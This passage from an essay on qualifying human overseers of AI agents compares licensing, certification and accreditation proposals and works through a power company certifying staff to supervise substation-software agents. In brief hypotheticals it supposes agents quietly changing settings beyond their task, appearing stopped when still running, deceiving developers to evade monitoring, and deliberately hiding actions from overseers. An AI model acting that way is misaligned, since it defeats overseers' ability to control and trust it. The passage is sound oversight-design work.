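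Commenters on *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024), a blog post about the proposal, asked who counts as an engineer and complained that licences create artificial shortages. One preferred private certificates. Sharma would let the board define the profession, including whether testing a model counts as engineering. If testing counted, evaluators would need the licence too.

The board would also need standards to enforce. Sharma admires the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, which thousands of experts spent six years preparing, and calls existing AI standards "threadbare" in comparison. Six years is a very long time in AI. Sharma answers that a profession can begin with crude rules against the worst practices. This is plausible for some rules, such as the rule against testing a medical model on the same scans it learned from, which will still apply to next year's models. It's much harder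 to write a lasting rule about how to supervise models.

### Certificates from professional bodies

Professional bodies already offer voluntary credentials. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, certifies people in AI governance, and ISACA, an association of IT auditors, offers certificates in subjects such as AI auditing. Candidates take a multiple-choice exam and can pay to retake it if they fail. Holders must complete continuing education to keep the certificate, and either body can discipline a holder who breaks its code of ethics.

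These exams cover subjects such as law, risk management and audit, so they suit the person who writes a bank's AI policy better than the person who watches its agents. Even the legal questions can date quickly. When the EU postponed its high-risk duties, for example, the right answer to any question about their start date changed. In *ISACA CEO says AI compliance will be like 'SOX on steroids'* (Shepherd, 2026), ISACA's chief executive, Erik Prusch, said companies would have to comply with AI rules five or even ten times faster than they did with America's 2002 financial reporting law, and without a settled framework. People who write certification exams face the same time pressure and lack of a framework.

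### Britain starts with people

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) found that the quality of existing certificates in AI assurance, the work of checking whether AI systems are safe and do what they should, was hard to judge. None came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body. Customers therefore can't rely on UKAS's approval when comparing the certificates, though the certificates may still be good.

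The government considered certifying or registering people, certifying methods of assurance, and accrediting firms, and chose to begin with people. Standards for methods were still developing, and it worried that certifying a method might imply a consensus that did not exist. An examination of people could also imply a false consensus, since its answer key would have to treat some methods as correct. The government partly recognised this problem and thought that immediately setting up a regulated industry body "may be premature".

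In June 2026 a consortium led by BCS, the chartered institute for IT, began to write a skills framework and a voluntary code of ethics, both due within the consortium's first year. Certification would come later, probably starting with auditors, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). The consortium has not yet decided what a test would contain, how long a certificate would last or what would happen to people who failed.

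People would probably show that they follow the code by joining a professional register. If the register opens before a test of competence exists, customers might assume that the people on it are good at the job. To avoid this, every entry could state that nobody has tested the person's skill.

Britain has enough people for a job analysis, because about 12,500 already work in AI assurance. techUK, a trade association, describes them as "largely piecing it together themselves", so a survey alone would not be enough. The consortium could also give auditors from ten firms the same AI system with known faults and compare what they find. If the firms found very different faults, it would be too early to write their current methods into a standard.

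### America starts with organisations

American proposals would mostly have the organisations that evaluate AI developers approved, and let those organisations choose their own staff. One example is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft of a federal bill. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would certify "independent verification organizations". Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to retain one to audit their compliance with the bill's transparency requirements.

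Checking transparency is easier than checking safety. An auditor can confirm that a developer published a risk report without knowing enough to find mistakes in it. An organisation that is well qualified for transparency audits could therefore be poorly qualified to test a model for dangerous abilities.

California's legislature passed a similar bill, SB 813, which would have the state set qualifications for verification organisations, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. Another Californian bill, which the California State Assembly analysed, defines an AI auditor as a person or an organisation, so it would also cover individuals working alone.

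*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, argues that there is not yet an independent private market for checking AI developers, so the government should check them itself at first and gradually hand the work over to private bodies it has approved. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. It criticizes the current reliance of safety claims on evaluations by developers themselves or by vendors they choose. Separate funding would remove one reason for evaluators to be lenient, but it wouldn't make them more skilful.

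Evaluators also disagree about whom to trust. In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors under the White House accord. The question is a good one, though Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain if the accord required them. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. An accreditor could partly separate the question of competence from that of honesty by giving every team the same models with hidden abilities and publishing how many of those abilities each team found. That would show which teams are competent, but critics might still doubt that a competent team would report its results honestly.

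### The same five tests

The earlier history suggests five questions to ask of any such qualification. Where does its standard come from? Who examines the first examiners? Do candidates rehearse rare failures? What makes a holder requalify? Can anyone withdraw the qualification when evidence shows the holder is unsafe?

| Proposal | Source of the standard | Check on the first examiners | Rare failures rehearsed | Trigger for requalification | Withdrawal on evidence |
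|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI driver's licence | International body | Government audits the issuers | No | New models, if they require it | Not specified |
| Sharma's licence for engineers | Federal board and professional associations | Not specified | Not specified | Left to the board | Yes, after a complaint |
| IAPP and ISACA certificates | Each body's own experts | Each body | No | Continuing education, on a schedule | Mainly for misconduct |
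| UK assurance profession | Skills framework that draws on neighbouring fields | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided, but a register could remove people who break the code |
| US accreditation of evaluators | Federal or state government | Under ARI's plan, government does the work first | Not specified | Not specified | Likely for organisations, less clear for individuals |

Several of these entries are open to dispute. Sharma's proposal looks strongest in the last column because it has a board, investigations and penalties, but it would have courts judge engineers by the customary practice of their profession. That standard protects engineers who reasonably hold a minority view, which is sensible in a young field, but it also protects people who share a mistake with everyone else. The operators who cut the emergency cooling at Three Mile Island followed professional custom, so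 a tribunal applying this standard might well have let them keep their licences. A board should be able to require retraining when customary practice turns out to be dangerous, without having to show that anyone did wrong.

Enforcement is also in doubt. Sharma concedes that American medical boards often lack the staff and money to discipline doctors properly, and proposes generous funding and a separate enforcement agency. Without these, the "yes" in the table would describe the written rules more than their enforcement.

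The British entries are blank because the consortium has not finished its work. Blanks are better than careless entries, and a poor score would be unfair. But a deployer that needs overseers this year can't use unfinished work, which is also being designed for people who check AI systems from outside.

ARI's answer on the first examiners also needs some qualification, because government staff would have to learn from somebody, most likely the developers and the existing evaluators. But they could practise and make mistakes before the government used them to judge others. Lockwood similarly inspected aircraft before he had any regulations to apply, but he already had more than ten years of flying experience when he was hired.

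The American entries on withdrawal depend on what the government approves. If an organisation loses its certification because its evaluators missed a dangerous ability, those evaluators can join another certified organisation the next week. An accreditor could reduce this problem by keeping a confidential record of who worked on each failed evaluation. The accreditor should also check whether the developer gave the evaluators enough time and access.

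None of the proposals in the table clearly includes rehearsing rare failures, which is their most serious gap. The driver's licence would cover the most operators but test them the least. A regulator combining the proposals now could reasonably take the staged approach from Britain, public examiners from ARI and a disciplinary board from Sharma, but it would still have to write the practical test itself.

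### A power company that needs six overseers

Suppose a power company uses a team of AI agents to maintain the software that controls its substations. The agents read fault reports, write fixes, test them on a copy of the system, and ask for permission to install them. The company wants six named employees to supervise this work. None of the proposals above would give them a suitable qualification soon, so the company creates a provisional one.

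It starts with a task list. Analysts watch the engineers who now maintain the software by hand, and study the system's design and its past faults. They arrive at five tasks:

1. give the agents a job and only the permissions it needs;
2. compare each proposed change with the original fault and with the log of what the agents did;
3. decide whether and when to install the change;
4. stop the agents, and confirm that they have stopped;
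5. restore the old software and run a substation by hand.

The analysts would probably miss the last task if they watched people work only on quiet days. The company accepts applications only from engineers who can already write this kind of software.

Each task then needs a set of failures for candidates to rehearse. For example, an agent might correct a fault at one substation and quietly change a setting at another, or the dashboard might show that all the agents have stopped when one is still working. Company engineers choose half the failures, and an outside group chooses the rest from incidents elsewhere. Mandatory incident reports would help the group find them. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, for instance, would count certain cases of a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring as critical safety incidents. Candidates practise with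 the real agents on a copy of the control system, and instructors script the failures that the agents rarely produce.

The examination consists of 200 proposed changes, 40 of which contain planted faults that the candidates haven't seen. At ten minutes a change, it takes about 33 hours, so the company spreads it over several weeks.

The company sets the pass mark by working backwards from the harm it will accept. Suppose the agents propose 2,000 changes a year, ten of which could cut off customers, and automatic checks catch eight of those ten. Two dangerous changes a year then reach the overseers, or eight in four years. If the company will accept one dangerous change getting through every four years, the overseers must catch seven of the eight, or 87.5 percent.

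A single overseer who caught only 80 percent would fall short of the target, so the company has two people check every change separately. If each catches 80 percent, together they meet the target as long as the second person catches at least three-eighths of what the first one misses. The second person may catch less than that if both took the same course and learned the same blind spots, so the company also plans to measure how much their misses overlap.

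A pass therefore takes 32 of the 40 faults. Candidates must also approve at least 144 of the 160 sound changes, because otherwise they could pass by rejecting everything. If the faults are equally hard, the first condition sorts people fairly well:

| True share of faults caught | Chance of catching at least 32 of 40 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 98% |
| 80% | 59% |
| 70% | 11% |
| 60% | Under 1% |

A candidate exactly at the standard fails about four times in ten. Because this is harsh, the company lets people who fail retrain and try once more with new faults.

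Successful candidates then do three months of supervised work. Nobody has supervised these agents before, so two senior engineers go first. The outside group examines them with faults that neither has seen, and each then checks the other's decisions. The two engineers then supervise the remaining candidates, recording their own decision on each change before they see the candidate's. Candidates begin with changes to display screens and reports. They move on to the software of a single substation only if they also keep catching planted faults, because a short record without accidents would show very little.

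The certificate lets an overseer approve only the kinds of change it names, and only for the model, agent permissions and substations it names. It also limits each overseer to 30 changes a shift, which take five hours to check. It excludes changes to the software for protective relays, which cut the power when a line fails, because a mistake there might stay hidden until the next storm. Two engineers must write and check those changes by hand.

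The certificate expires when the company switches to a new model or makes a major change to the agents' tools or permissions. Before switching models, the company runs the old and new models on 500 past jobs of each main kind, briefs the overseers on the differences, and retests them with 20 faults typical of the new model. The contract requires the developer to keep the old model available for 90 days.

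That promise could still fail if the developer discovers a security flaw and has to withdraw the old model overnight, because all six certificates would lapse at once. The overseers would then hold a restricted certificate for the next 30 days, under which the agents may suggest changes but an engineer has to rewrite and install them by hand. This is much slower, but it keeps the substations running while the overseers requalify.

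Between model changes, each overseer meets one planted fault a week, either on the copy of the system or with a block that prevents installation. Three misses in any set of ten lead to a retest. The chance of this is about 7 percent for an overseer who catches 90 percent of faults, 32 percent for one who catches 80 percent, and 83 percent for one who catches 60 percent. Because some good overseers will face a retest by chance, three misses alone should not end the certificate. An overseer who fails the retest loses the certificate until they have retrained and passed, and their manager can't waive this.

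### Evidence and judgement in the example

Some of these steps have much better support than others.

| Step | Evidence for it | What the company has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Task list and choice of candidates | In small studies, more experienced radiologists and programmers caught more errors | Which tasks matter most |
| Rehearsed failures | After a short course, pilots escaped from simulated cloud in 59 of 60 trials | Which failures to include, and how much harm to accept |
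| Supervised work | Japanese surgeons with more supervised cases had fewer complications | Whether overseers learn as surgeons do, and whether three months is enough |
| Limits on scope | Surgeons had to learn each keyhole operation largely afresh | Where to draw the limits |
| Expiry with the model | Only indirect, since models change but nobody has measured the effect on overseers | Almost all of it, including the 30-day fallback |
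| Weekly planted faults | The error rates of the rule follow from arithmetic | Whether planted faults resemble real ones |

The pass mark depends heavily on the guess that ten changes in 2,000 are dangerous. If the true number is 30, the same overseers would let through three times as many dangerous changes. The company should revise the figure as it collects data, and tell its regulator when it does.

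The scheme would fail if the company and the outside group shared a false belief about the system. For example, they might both assume a change that works on the copy will also work in a real substation. If the copy leaves out a delay in some old equipment, no planted fault will involve that delay, and overseers could score 95 percent without learning to look for it. Installing each change at one unimportant substation first, and waiting a week, would catch some of these mistakes.

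It would also fail to prevent harm that builds up slowly. Fifty changes might each reduce a safety margin by a harmless amount and together remove it. Overseers who judge one change at a time could approve all fifty and still meet the standard of their examination. The company needs someone else, qualified by a different test, to review the whole system every month.

Planted faults also do not show how well overseers would do against an agent that deliberately hides what it is doing. People wrote most of the faults, and a capable model might conceal its actions better than people can. The company has to design the system to limit the damage such an agent could do, for instance by giving the agents no route to the real substations except through the approval system.

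The last weakness is staffing. If only three of eight engineers pass, managers will want to lower the pass mark to 28. The company should agree with its regulator beforehand to run the agents for fewer hours instead. That agreement will be hardest to keep during a major storm, when the control software may need urgent changes and the three qualified overseers have already worked all night.
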